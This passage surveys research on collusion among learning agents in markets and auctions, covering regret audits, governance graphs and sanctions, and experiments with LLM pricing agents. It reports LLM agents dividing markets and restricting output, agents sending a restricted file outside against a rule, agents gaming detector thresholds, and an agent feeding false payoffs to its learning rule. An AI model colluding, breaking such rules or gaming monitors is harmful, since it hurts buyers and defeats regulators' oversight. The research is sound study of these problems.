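In their main example, two Q-learning programs, Alice and Bob, each start every round with 2 dollars and either invest them in a shared pool or hold them back. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets 3.60 when both invest and 2.00 when neither does. A lone holdout gets 3.80 and a lone investor 1.80. Holding back is the dominant strategy, but the programs spend most of their time investing. They go through a cycle:

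1. While both invest, each program tries holding back in about 5% of rounds and earns 3.80 instead of 3.60. Its estimate for holding back slowly rises until it exceeds its estimate for investing.
2. One program, say Alice, switches. Investing now earns Bob only 1.80, so Bob's estimate for investing falls quickly and Bob switches too.
3. Both programs now earn 2.00 in most rounds, so their estimates for holding back fall quickly. They rarely try investing, so those estimates barely change.
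4. Holding back soon looks worse than investing, and both switch back at about the same time.

Each program errs by comparing what it earns when both hold back with what it earned when both invested. Alice never learns how bad it is to invest alone, because Bob starts investing again before Alice has gathered enough evidence.

More exploration would correct this. For programs that start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cooperative pattern can persist only if the share of rounds in which a program picks at random is below

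1 − √((2 − g)/g).

With g at 1.8, the programs would have to pick at random in two-thirds of rounds to be sure of escaping the cycle, but researchers usually have them do so in 10% of rounds or fewer. With g at 1.1, investing together is worth so little that 10% is enough.

The Cournot firms can fall into the same cycle. If each can produce only 15 or 20 units, they earn 450 each when both produce 15 and 400 each when both produce 20. If one produces 15 and the other 20, the smaller producer earns 375 and the larger one 500. When I put these payoffs into Banchio and Mantegazza's equations with 10% exploration, I again found a stable pattern in which both firms restrict output most of the time.

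The underlying problem is that a program updates its estimate for a frequent action much faster than for a rare one. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns to play its dominant strategy. It could equalize the speeds by working out, after every round, what the other action would have earned, or by giving each result more weight the less often it takes that action. If the dominant strategy is only weakly dominant, like honest bidding, the proof also requires rivals to keep trying all their actions.

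### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) also removes the objection that spontaneous coupling is a failure to optimise, since either program would earn more by holding back. The paper models two sellers with no production costs. In each round, a buyer buys one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. A monopolist would charge 1, while competing sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to zero.

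Suppose the first seller uses a no-regret learner and the second picks a random price between 0 and 1 each round, ignoring the first seller's prices. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0.5. A no-regret learner plays its best response in nearly every round against a rival whose strategy never changes, so the first seller charges 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, so it earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

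Any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing also keeps prices high, and the first seller profits too. If the second seller earns c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a c/2 fraction of rounds. The first seller could have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2. Since it has no regret, it must earn at least about that much.

The second seller can do much better than uniform random pricing. Suppose it draws prices between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1 so that the chance of a price of at least p is 1/(ep). The learner then earns about 0.37 whatever it charges in that range, and a slight adjustment to the probabilities makes a price near 1 the learner's best choice. Each seller earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same average price numerically.

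Whether this is a mistake depends on how regret is measured. Ordinary regret compares a program's results with what it would have earned by always playing one fixed action. A stricter measure, called swap regret or calibrated regret, is how much more the program would have earned by replacing every use of each action with another action. The matching rock-paper-scissors players described earlier have no ordinary regret but a lot of swap regret, because each could have replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock.

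Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the first seller's program has no swap regret and the second seller's uses its best fixed distribution of prices, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching programs. The sellers' choices of software are therefore in equilibrium. Neither program makes threats and both sellers are optimising, so a ban on threats wouldn't bring prices down.

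The result holds for a market with two sellers and a buyer who purchases the same amount at any price up to 1, so the exact figures wouldn't carry over to most real markets. It also depends on which learning programs are paired. Mean-based learners, such as multiplicative weights, almost never choose actions that have done clearly worse than others so far. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use such learners. The buyer therefore pays either almost nothing, 0.375, or 0.74 under the same rules, depending on which programs the sellers run.

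### Truthful auctions with learning bidders

Auctions are a harder test for the rules because a designer can make honest bidding a dominant strategy. Yet in the second-price auctions described earlier, the low-value bidder did not learn to bid its value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this holds for multiplicative-weights bidders in general. If the bidders' values are v and w, with v the higher, the high bidder's bids end up spread evenly between w and v, while the low bidder's remain spread over the whole range from 0 to w.

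First-price auctions, where bidders normally have to shade their bids, work better with these learners. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bidding of two mean-based learners settles down, the high-value bidder wins and pays about w. The learners' owners then have no reason to misreport their values to their own programs, even though economists consider this auction open to manipulation. The second-price auction, which economists call truthful, does reward owners for misreporting to learners of this kind.

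The second-price result depends on circumstances outside the auction's rules. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that mean-based learners do converge to honest bidding in second-price auctions if their values are drawn from a distribution and they first explore for a while. A bidder whose rivals sometimes have low values can discover that honest bidding is profitable. Aggarwal and colleagues show that even with fixed values, the low-value bidder learns to bid honestly if it learns strictly faster than its rival.

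Aggarwal and colleagues fix this by making the honest bid strictly better than every other bid. For example, in 1% of auctions, the seller could instead pick one of the two bidders at random, draw a price between 0 and 1, and sell to that bidder if its bid is at least the price. A bidder with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.3 would miss every sale at a price between 0.3 and 0.5. It would lose an average of 0.02 each time the seller picks it, or 0.0001 per auction overall. Over a million auctions, the loss adds up to 100, which is enough for a learner to notice.

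The repair costs the seller some revenue because it sometimes sells to the wrong bidder. If the seller must use the same auction throughout, its total loss over T rounds, relative to a second-price auction among honest bidders, grows roughly like T^(3/4). If it can start with a randomised auction and switch once to an ordinary one, the loss grows only like √T. Ignoring constants, the losses over a million rounds are about 32,000 and 1,000 respectively. The seller must fix the time of the switch in advance, or bidders could gain by influencing it. The proofs assume mean-based bidders who never bid above their values.

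Spontaneous coupling needs a different fix. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose Q-learning programs chose which of three keywords to bid on in second-price auctions. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs each program learned to avoid the other's most valuable keyword, which doubled their expected profits. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a designer can prevent such coupling by telling each bidder, after every auction, what it would have earned from each possible bid. Google's display-advertising auctions already do something similar by reporting the minimum bid that would have won.

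This feedback would not help the low-value bidder in Aggarwal and colleagues' model, which already knows what every bid would have earned. The bidder's problem is that every bid would have earned zero. A designer therefore has to know why learners are failing before choosing a repair. Both repairs change the rules, so they support the case for mechanism design, but only if the designer knows what kind of programs will take part.

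Neither repair deals with side payments. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* explains why these cost so little in a second-price auction. The losing bidders earn nothing anyway, so the bidder with the highest value can get them all to bid zero by splitting an arbitrarily small sum among them.

### Limits on what learning can reach

Two theorems limit a designer's ability to avoid such case-by-case repairs by giving all agents a learning rule that always finds an equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved the first in 2003, for uncoupled rules, under which an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' payoffs. As So and Ma (2025) summarise it in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, the theorem rules out uncoupled learning that converges to all Nash equilibria and is robust to small disturbances. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues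 (2023) dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules and proved that in some games no rule that maps the agents' current strategies to their next ones can reach a Nash equilibrium from every starting point.

These theorems have limited importance for a designer, who doesn't need a learning rule that works in every game. So and Ma note that, under several standard kinds of learning, agents can robustly converge to strict equilibria, in which each agent has a single best action, and to no others. The fine for shirking described earlier creates a strict equilibrium. The equilibrium between the solver and the auditor, in which both choose at random, isn't strict, which fits with Agarwal and colleagues' decision to keep adjusting the rewards.

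Learning can also make outcomes better than equilibrium analysis suggests. Computer scientists often judge a system by its price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For traffic games in which delays rise linearly with the number of users, this ratio is at most 5/2. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that the equilibria behind this bound are unstable, so learners tend to move away from them.

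A standard example has three drivers, each choosing between a two-road route and a three-road route. Each driver's delay on a road equals the number of cars on it. If all three take their short routes, they share no roads and each has a total delay of 2. If all three take their long routes, the routes overlap and each has a total delay of 5. A driver who switches alone still has a delay of 5, so this outcome is an equilibrium. But once one driver has switched, each of the others can cut their delay by 2 by switching too. Any experimenting is therefore likely to move all three out of the worst case and onto the short routes.

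With very large populations, Piliouras and colleagues find the opposite problem. Suppose two identical roads each have a travel time of x⁴, where x is the share of drivers on the road. The only equilibrium is an even split, with a travel time of 1/16. If drivers respond strongly to delays, too many switch to the emptier road at once. If they all swing together from one road to the other, every trip takes 1, which is 16 times as long. Piliouras and colleagues prove that for other exponents p, the loss can be as large as a factor of 2^p. Drivers converge to equilibrium only if they adjust in small enough steps, as they do in Sandholm's smooth model, and a planner who controls only the tolls can't ensure that they will.

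### Auditing a program's regret

If the outcome depends on the learning program, a regulator could set a standard for the program. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the data that sellers' pricing programs record. For each seller, the auditor estimates calibrated regret, the stricter measure defined above. A high value means the seller kept passing up more profitable prices, which a competing firm wouldn't do. Earlier work showed that prices become competitive if all sellers drive this measure to zero.

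The auditor needs to estimate what demand would have been at prices the seller didn't charge, so the original proposal requires each program to choose every price with at least some small probability. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. If a seller never tries a price, the paper's test assumes the demand at that price that would make the seller's regret as high as the data allow. The seller passes if its regret is still low under that assumption.

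The second paper also explains why ordinary regret would be too weak a standard. In its example market, one seller uses a mean-based learner and the other manipulates that learner into charging high prices in a constant fraction of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in competition, yet end up with almost no ordinary regret. Piliouras and colleagues go further, constructing no-regret programs that settle on strictly dominated actions, so a seller could pass an audit of ordinary regret while doing something that is never in its immediate interest.

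An audit of calibrated regret can miss collusion because the auditor may not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues' audit passes any seller whose prices would be competitive for some plausible cost. In the Cournot example, an auditor who thinks a unit cost of 55 is plausible will pass both colluding firms, since honest firms with that cost would also produce 15 units each.

Better information about costs lets the auditor catch more collusion. If the auditor can establish that unit costs are at most 45, colluding firms that produce 15 units each show a regret of at least 25 and fail. They could still pass by behaving like honest firms with a cost of 45. Each would produce about 18.3 units, the price would be about 63.3 instead of the competitive 60, and each would earn about 428 instead of 400. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness when they audited simulated Q-learning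 sellers, which failed when the range of allowed costs was narrow and passed when it was wide. They suggest combining the audit with an investigation of what costs are reasonable in the industry.

The audit also has to cover every seller. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, the first seller has no swap regret and would pass, although the buyer pays 0.74. The second seller would fail, since it could earn far more by always charging slightly less than the first. But its owner doesn't want to change programs, because the first seller's program would then adapt and the high prices would disappear, so someone else has to impose the standard.

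I think the most serious objection is that low regret isn't always desirable. When the two software agents in the prisoner's dilemma both work, each has a regret of 2 per round for not shirking, so both would fail the audit, though they would pass if they both shirked. A regret standard pushes programs to compete as if each round were the only one. This helps buyers when sellers would otherwise collude, but it also prevents agents from sustaining useful cooperation through repetition. The regulator has to decide in advance which situation it is dealing with.

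### A rule that agents would want to abandon

A designer who wants cooperation could instead give agents a learning rule designed to reach the highest total payoff. Such rules exist even for agents that see only their own past actions and payoffs, a condition called complete uncoupling. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) analyses one in which each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent almost always repeats its last action, and a discontent one picks at random. The higher an agent's latest payoff, the more likely it is to become content. If all agents follow this rule and experiment very rarely, they spend nearly all their time at outcomes with the highest total payoff for the agents themselves.

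The guarantee applies to finite games that are interdependent. In such a game, whatever everyone is currently doing, any group of agents that leaves someone out can change at least one outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Without this condition, an agent causing harm might never receive any sign that others were discontent.

In October 2026, Shah and Marden proved that agents would have a reason to abandon any rule of this kind. Their theorem states that no completely uncoupled learning rule has both of these properties:

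- If every agent follows the rule, it leads them only to outcomes with the highest total payoff, in every finite interdependent game.
- In every finite interdependent game, no agent can increase its own long-run payoff by switching alone to another completely uncoupled rule.

In the proof, one agent keeps following the rule but feeds it false payoffs. Suppose two agents can each work or shirk, with the true payoffs below, and the first agent replaces its payoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9.

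| Outcome | True payoffs | True total | First agent's false payoff | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Only the first works | 0 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Only the second works | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Both shirk | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The second agent sees only its own payoffs, so the pair behaves exactly as if the false payoffs were real. A rule with the first property must therefore lead them to the outcome with the highest total under those false payoffs, in which only the second agent works. The first agent then gets 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

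Shah and Marden prove that if even one agent is faulty, always playing the same action or picking at random, no completely uncoupled rule can reliably lead the others to the best outcome in every interdependent game. An agent stuck on one action can break the chain of influence that interdependence requires, so that another agent gets no sign that it is hurting a third.

The theorem doesn't exclude a rule that works well in one particular game, or one that lets agents communicate or observe each other's actions, which Shah and Marden suggest may be necessary. It also doesn't cover payments. The trick is similar to how Kolumbus and Nisan's bidders could misreport their values to their own programs. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments would make this kind of exaggeration unprofitable for an agent acting alone, but someone would have to collect the reports and the money. A developer that runs all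 the agents could install the same rule in each. Where different firms run their own agents, someone would have to keep checking that the firms hadn't replaced the rule or altered the payoffs it receives.

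## The case for enforcement and revision while agents run

If firms can quietly replace an approved learning rule, a regulator has to keep checking on them and be ready to act. Some researchers make this ongoing enforcement the main safeguard. In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues set out the approach in *Institutional AI*, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried it on a simulated market in a companion paper of the same title.

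Pierucci and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on an AI agent's own goals and principles to make it comply. Training can leave a model with goals its developers didn't intend, and a capable model may ignore its written principles when they conflict with a goal. Agents that behave well alone can also start colluding when they interact repeatedly. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want compliance to be in an agent's interest whatever its motives are. A large enough fine achieves this in theory, as it did for the two software agents. In practice, someone has to detect violations, decide whether the evidence is sufficient and collect the fine for as long as the agents run.

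### The governance graph

Their proposal is a governance graph, which is a public list of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. Each move has a trigger and a waiting time before it can happen again. The market experiment used this version:

| Standing | Consequence for the firm | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warned | A public notice, with no cost | The warning expires |
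| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least 200 | Several clean rounds, or credits |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit for two clean rounds in a row and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. Pierucci and colleagues include these credits so that a firm with a bad record still has a reason to improve.

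Two programs operate the graph. The Oracle examines public evidence, such as quantities and market shares, and opens a case when it finds a pattern on the list of violations. The Controller then changes the firm's standing and applies the sanction, but only if the graph contains that move. The Controller records every action in a log that nobody can edit. In the market experiment, the Oracle was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds. It received no payoff for checking, so unlike the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' model, it had no incentive to stop once the firms behaved.

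The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose. But it punishes a small pricing anomaly as harshly as a blatant cartel. Adding a warning brings the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines brings it to eighteen or more, any of which the designer could get wrong.

Checking a graph is still easier than checking the agents, though Pierucci and colleagues overstate by how much. They argue that a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact badly, whereas the designer has to verify the graph only once, however many agents use it. But part of verifying a graph is confirming that the sanctions exceed the gains from misconduct, which depend on the number of agents. In the Cournot market with one good, full collusion earns each firm an extra 50 per round if there are two firms, 75 if there are three and 81 if there are four,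 so a fine just large enough to deter two firms would be too small for three.

### How large a sanction has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is what the sanction costs the firm, and Δπ is the firm's gain from colluding. In the two-firm example, each firm earns 450 per round by colluding and 400 by competing, so Δπ is 50. If the regulator catches colluders in 10% of rounds, the sanction must be at least 500. The probability and the gain have to cover the same period. A regulator with a 10% chance of catching colluders once every ten rounds would need a sanction of 5,000, because the firms would gain 500 between checks.

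A smaller sanction can be enough if the firms are tempted to cheat on each other. Suppose each produces 15 units until someone deviates, and values next round's profit at 0.9 of this round's. An expected fine of 40 per round then makes deviating worthwhile, provided the deviating firm escapes it.

As in the software example, false alarms push the required sanction up. If the regulator wrongly sanctions honest firms with probability f, S must be at least Δπ/(p − f), and an honest firm loses fS per round on average. With a 10% chance of catching colluders, the figures are:

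| False alarms per round | Sanction needed | Honest firm's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 |
| 2% | 625 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 8% | 2,500 | 200 |

At 5%, an honest firm loses as much as it could have gained by colluding in a market without a regulator. At 8%, it loses half its profit and might prefer to leave the market.

Appeals can reduce this cost. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes a judicial body for agent societies, partly because wrongly sanctioned agents would otherwise have no recourse. If appeals overturned half of all false alarms and no correct decisions, a false-alarm rate of 2% would fall to 1%. The necessary sanction would then be about 556, and the honest firm's average loss would fall from 12.5 to 5.6.

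The form of the sanction matters as well as its size. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines don't affect the price a cartel eventually charges. A fixed fine may persuade firms not to form a cartel. But an existing cartel pays the same fine at any price, so its most profitable price doesn't change, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

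In the two-firm market, the overcharge is the amount by which the price exceeds the competitive price of 60, multiplied by the quantity sold. If the firms expect to pay back a quarter of the overcharge on average, the price that maximises their joint profit falls from 70 to about 66.7. If they expect to pay back half, it falls to 60. With a 10% chance of detection, damages would have to be five times the overcharge for the expected repayment to reach half.

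### A market with an enforcer

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built their experiment on a finding by Lin and colleagues, whose language-model agents learned to divide a market. In the main setting, each firm could make one of two goods for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper good was different for each firm. If the firms competed, each would produce 46.7 units of its cheaper good and 26.7 of the other. Both goods would sell for about 63.3, and each firm would earn about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead produced only its cheaper good and acted as a monopolist, prices would rise to 70 and each firm's profit to 1,800.

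In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and consumer surplus fell to 73% of its competitive level. Lin and colleagues report that firms never returned to a market they had left, although returning would have paid in the short run, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. With the monopoly quantities above, a returning firm could earn an extra 200 per round until its rival responded. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

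Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a similar market under three conditions. The first had no governance. In the second, each agent's prompt included a prohibition on collusion, market division and restricting output, but nothing enforced it. In the third, the Oracle and the Controller enforced the governance graph, and agents received a notice of their standing every round. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers matched each model with itself and with each of the others, and ran each of the six resulting configurations 15 times per condition.

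Each run received a grade from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far it exceeded the competitive benchmark on two measures: how concentrated each market was in one firm's hands and how specialised each firm was in one good.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
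| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement improved the average grade in all six configurations (lower is better). The written prohibition had mixed effects, improving Grok-4 Fast's grade from 3.20 to 2.40 but worsening GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

Converted into shares of output, the specialisation figures mean that the more specialised firm in each run put an average of about 82% of its output into one good without governance, 81% with the written prohibition and 67% with enforcement. The share in the competitive equilibrium is 64%.

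The Controller sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 governed runs, so the agents did not simply heed the threat of enforcement. Across all 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. In the deterrence calculation, by contrast, firms that understand the sanctions comply and pay only for false alarms. The notices mentioned possible penalties but gave the rate only to firms already paying a penalty, so the agents may have had to learn the cost from experience.

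The lower fines were also fairly weak. Full division raises each firm's profit by about 356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it would have to apply in more than half of all rounds to remove the gain. A 100% fine would have to apply in a fifth of them.

### Whether the agents stopped colluding

The experiment gives good evidence that enforcement changed what the agents did. It is harder to say whether enforcement made them compete, because the researchers graded collusion with the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the Oracle used to open cases. The notices also contained advice to diversify across goods and avoid lasting market division. An agent that followed this advice would score as less collusive even if buyers were no better off.

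The grades can miss collusion entirely. Suppose both firms start from the competitive equilibrium and cut their output of each good by 18%. Prices rise to 70, the same as under full monopoly, and each firm's profit rises from 1,444 to about 1,582. But the run would get a grade of 0, because the firms' market shares and the mix of goods they produce don't change.

Agents showed some sign of adjusting to the rules' limits. The Herfindahl index measures concentration as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, so with two firms it runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. The rules gave fined firms no relief while the index was above 0.65. The index averaged about 0.63 in the governed runs, compared with the roughly 0.54 expected under competition. This is only suggestive, because individual runs may have varied widely around that average.

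The profit figures don't show whether buyers benefited either. The firms' combined profit over a whole run fell by 16%, from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 with enforcement, but fines account for part of that fall. The "profit excess" that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report divides a whole run's profit by the competitive profit of a single round, so it doesn't show how far profits were above the competitive level. They also don't report consumer surplus, which would be the most direct measure of the benefit to buyers.

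The comparison with the written prohibition also mixes two effects, because enforcement added both fines and a notice every round with the firm's current standing and instructions for improving it. A condition with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

Garra's September 2026 experiment is more informative on this point because it measured prices. Two firms, both running on DeepSeek-V3.1, set prices for 300 rounds. When the prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, average prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of unregulated runs, though rarely as high as a monopolist's. A written warning reduced these high prices but did not eliminate them. Subtracting expected damages from the firms' payoffs instead brought prices close to the benchmark. Adding a third seller that priced at random worked even better, pushing prices below the benchmark for a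 market with such a seller.

This supports the view that sanctions can reduce prices as well as the outward signs of collusion, at least when the sanctions depend on the price. The study was small and used only one inexpensive model, and its unregulated agents were already less collusive than the GPT-4 agents in the study it was meant to reproduce.

### When a written rule is enough

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions don't reliably bind agents that are trying to maximise profit. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, found a case where a written prohibition did. An agent had a restricted file and a task that required a specialist. It could use a specialist in its own organisation or earn more by sending the file outside, which was forbidden without approval. Each condition had 384 trials, divided among four models.

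| Condition | Trials with a violation | Tasks completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Best enforcement program | 0 | 367 |

The enforcement program blocked attempted violations in 51 trials, and in 44 of these the agent then finished the task in a permitted way. With the detailed rule, agents never attempted a violation.

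The difference from the market probably comes from the content of the rules. Abdullah X's detailed rule clearly identified the forbidden transfers, and obeying it reduced an agent's earnings only slightly, from 10 to 9 if the agent obtained approval. The market prohibition banned specialisation without specifying how much was too much. It also instructed agents to maximise their own firm's profit, which favours some specialisation even in a competitive market. The prohibition may have failed partly because it was vague. Even so, a written rule can't stop an agent that reads it and breaks it anyway, while Abdullah X's enforcement program stopped every attempt.

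### Lessons from human cartels

Competition authorities have long fought human cartels, so their methods are a natural source of ideas. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, sort these methods into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest a counterpart of each for AI agents. For example, they describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average nearly eliminated collusion between Q-learning programs.

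Leniency for firms that confess could be valuable because it gives colluders a reason to betray each other. When the European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. But a Q-learning program that has settled on high prices has no secret agreement to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee that doesn't need a confession. The regulator promises to top up the revenue of the first firm to cut its price if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. If the promise is credible, every firm wants to move first, prices return to the competitive level and the regulator never has to pay.

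French mobile telephony provides a good precedent for market design. Three operators avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012, then launched low-cost brands to defend their market share. Garra's result with a third seller is consistent with this.

Attribution is another part of the human approach, and it is harder to transfer to AI agents. Investigators can often trace a cartel to particular people and meetings, but an audit of AI agents may show that prices are too high without showing which agent, or which part of its training, is responsible. The developer of the model, the firm that fine-tuned it and the platform that hosts it could each blame the others.

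A regulator that fines every firm whenever prices are high doesn't have to work out which firm is to blame, but it could also protect the cartel. In the two-firm market, a firm that breaks ranks by raising its output to 22.5 units lowers the price only to 62.5. If the regulator fines both firms whenever the price is above 60, the firm that broke ranks is fined too, so it has less reason to break ranks.

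Sanctions that build up over time also require stable identities. Anyone can easily copy, slightly alter or restart an AI agent, and Idowu and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for when a modified model becomes a new agent. A governance graph is vulnerable to this because its first step is a warning with no fine. An agent that could return under a new identity after each warning would never pay a fine. A regulator could attach the agent's record to the firm that owns it, which should work where firms need a licence to trade. On a platform that anyone can join, the regulator could require newcomers to pay a deposit as large as the sanction.

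Collusion can also be hard to tell from useful cooperation. In the market with two goods, suppose each firm specialises completely in the good it makes more cheaply and produces 73.3 units of it. Total quantities and prices are then the same as under competition, so buyers lose nothing. Production costs fall because neither firm makes a good for 50 that the other can make for 40, and each firm's profit rises to about 1,711. Yet this outcome would get the worst possible grade in the market experiment. A regulator that punished it would prevent an efficient division of labour.

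Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing coordination in general could discourage legitimate cooperation, and that nobody may know what healthy competition looks like in new uses of AI. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues give a general formal definition of collusion between learning agents and report that three ways of changing the game reduce it. But a definition can separate the efficient specialists from the colluders only if it specifies whose welfare counts.

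Finally, agents can adapt to the detector. If a learning agent's payoff falls whenever it shows a certain pattern, it will learn to show that pattern less often, whether or not its conduct improves in other respects. Idowu and colleagues suggest random audits as well as those triggered by suspicious evidence. Less predictable enforcement is in tension with the governance graph, which is public so that agents can foresee the consequences of their actions and outsiders can check how the rules work. The notices in the market experiment were a compromise, since they named the patterns under review but not the thresholds.

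### Whether this is still mechanism design

Pierucci and colleagues call their approach mechanism design, and this seems right for the graph itself, which doesn't change while the agents run. A firm's standing does change, but by rules the designer fixed in advance, so it can be treated as part of the situation in a longer game. When choosing its output, a firm then considers both this round's profit and how a warning or a fine would affect later rounds. The designer never changes the agents' goals or learning methods.

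The framework has less to offer on revising the rules, which Pierucci and colleagues leave to future work on what they call meta-governance. In the market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues revised the rules before the reported runs. They tried a small set of candidate rules, discarded those that failed to reduce severe market division, tested the best ones on a second family of models, and then froze their choice. The average grade of 1.82 therefore comes from rules already tuned for this market. Such rules may need further changes in another market, or when the agents in the same market change.

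A designer could commit in advance to a procedure for revising the rules, which would still be mechanism design over a longer game. But agents that look ahead would consider how their present behaviour affects future rules. Suppose a regulator estimates firms' costs from this year's output and uses the estimate to set the output it expects next year. Colluding firms could keep output low, as if their costs were high, so that the regulator accepts low output next year too. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

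If the designer instead changes the rules whenever it sees fit, agents can't work out the whole game in advance, and a proof that the old rules deter misconduct doesn't carry over to the new ones. The result depends on the judgment and motives of whoever makes the changes. This kind of revision goes beyond mechanism design alone, and is the kind most likely to be needed when agents find behaviour the designer hadn't foreseen.

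It is harder to keep people in charge of these changes when agents adapt quickly. Idowu and colleagues note that human regulation evolves over years or decades, while AI agents can change strategies within hours or minutes. Automatic revision could keep up, but it raises the question of who is accountable for rules no person has reviewed. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should have a say in the values behind such institutions for as long as they bear the consequences, even if AI systems become able to design and run the institutions.

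Some more recent work treats revision as an experimental problem. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes using principles from political economy and organisational theory to form hypotheses about how rules affect groups of agents, and then testing them. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) checks whether more capable agents would have solved the same problem without new rules, a comparison the market experiment lacked. More capable agents could well make collusion worse, since they may be better at sustaining high prices.

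## How far rules change what learning agents do: evidence from pricing and auctions

The theorems described so far leave open how often learning agents collude in practice and whether changing the rules stops them. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which programs set prices or place bids. Several studies use the same simulated market, which makes it easier to see why their results differ.

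### Q-learning sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of potential buyers is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing, so when a seller raises its price, some of its buyers switch to its rival, some buy nothing, and the rest stay. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

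Each seller was a Q-learning program that chose one of 15 prices based on both sellers' last prices. It had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 situations. The programs picked prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain,

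Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. It was between 0.70 and 0.90 for all the learning speeds and exploration rates they tried. In the version they studied most closely it was 0.85, which is what two sellers would earn at a common price of about 1.77. Random swings in demand lowered it to 0.80 or 0.70, depending on their size. With three sellers it was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

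To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, however large the first cut had been. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

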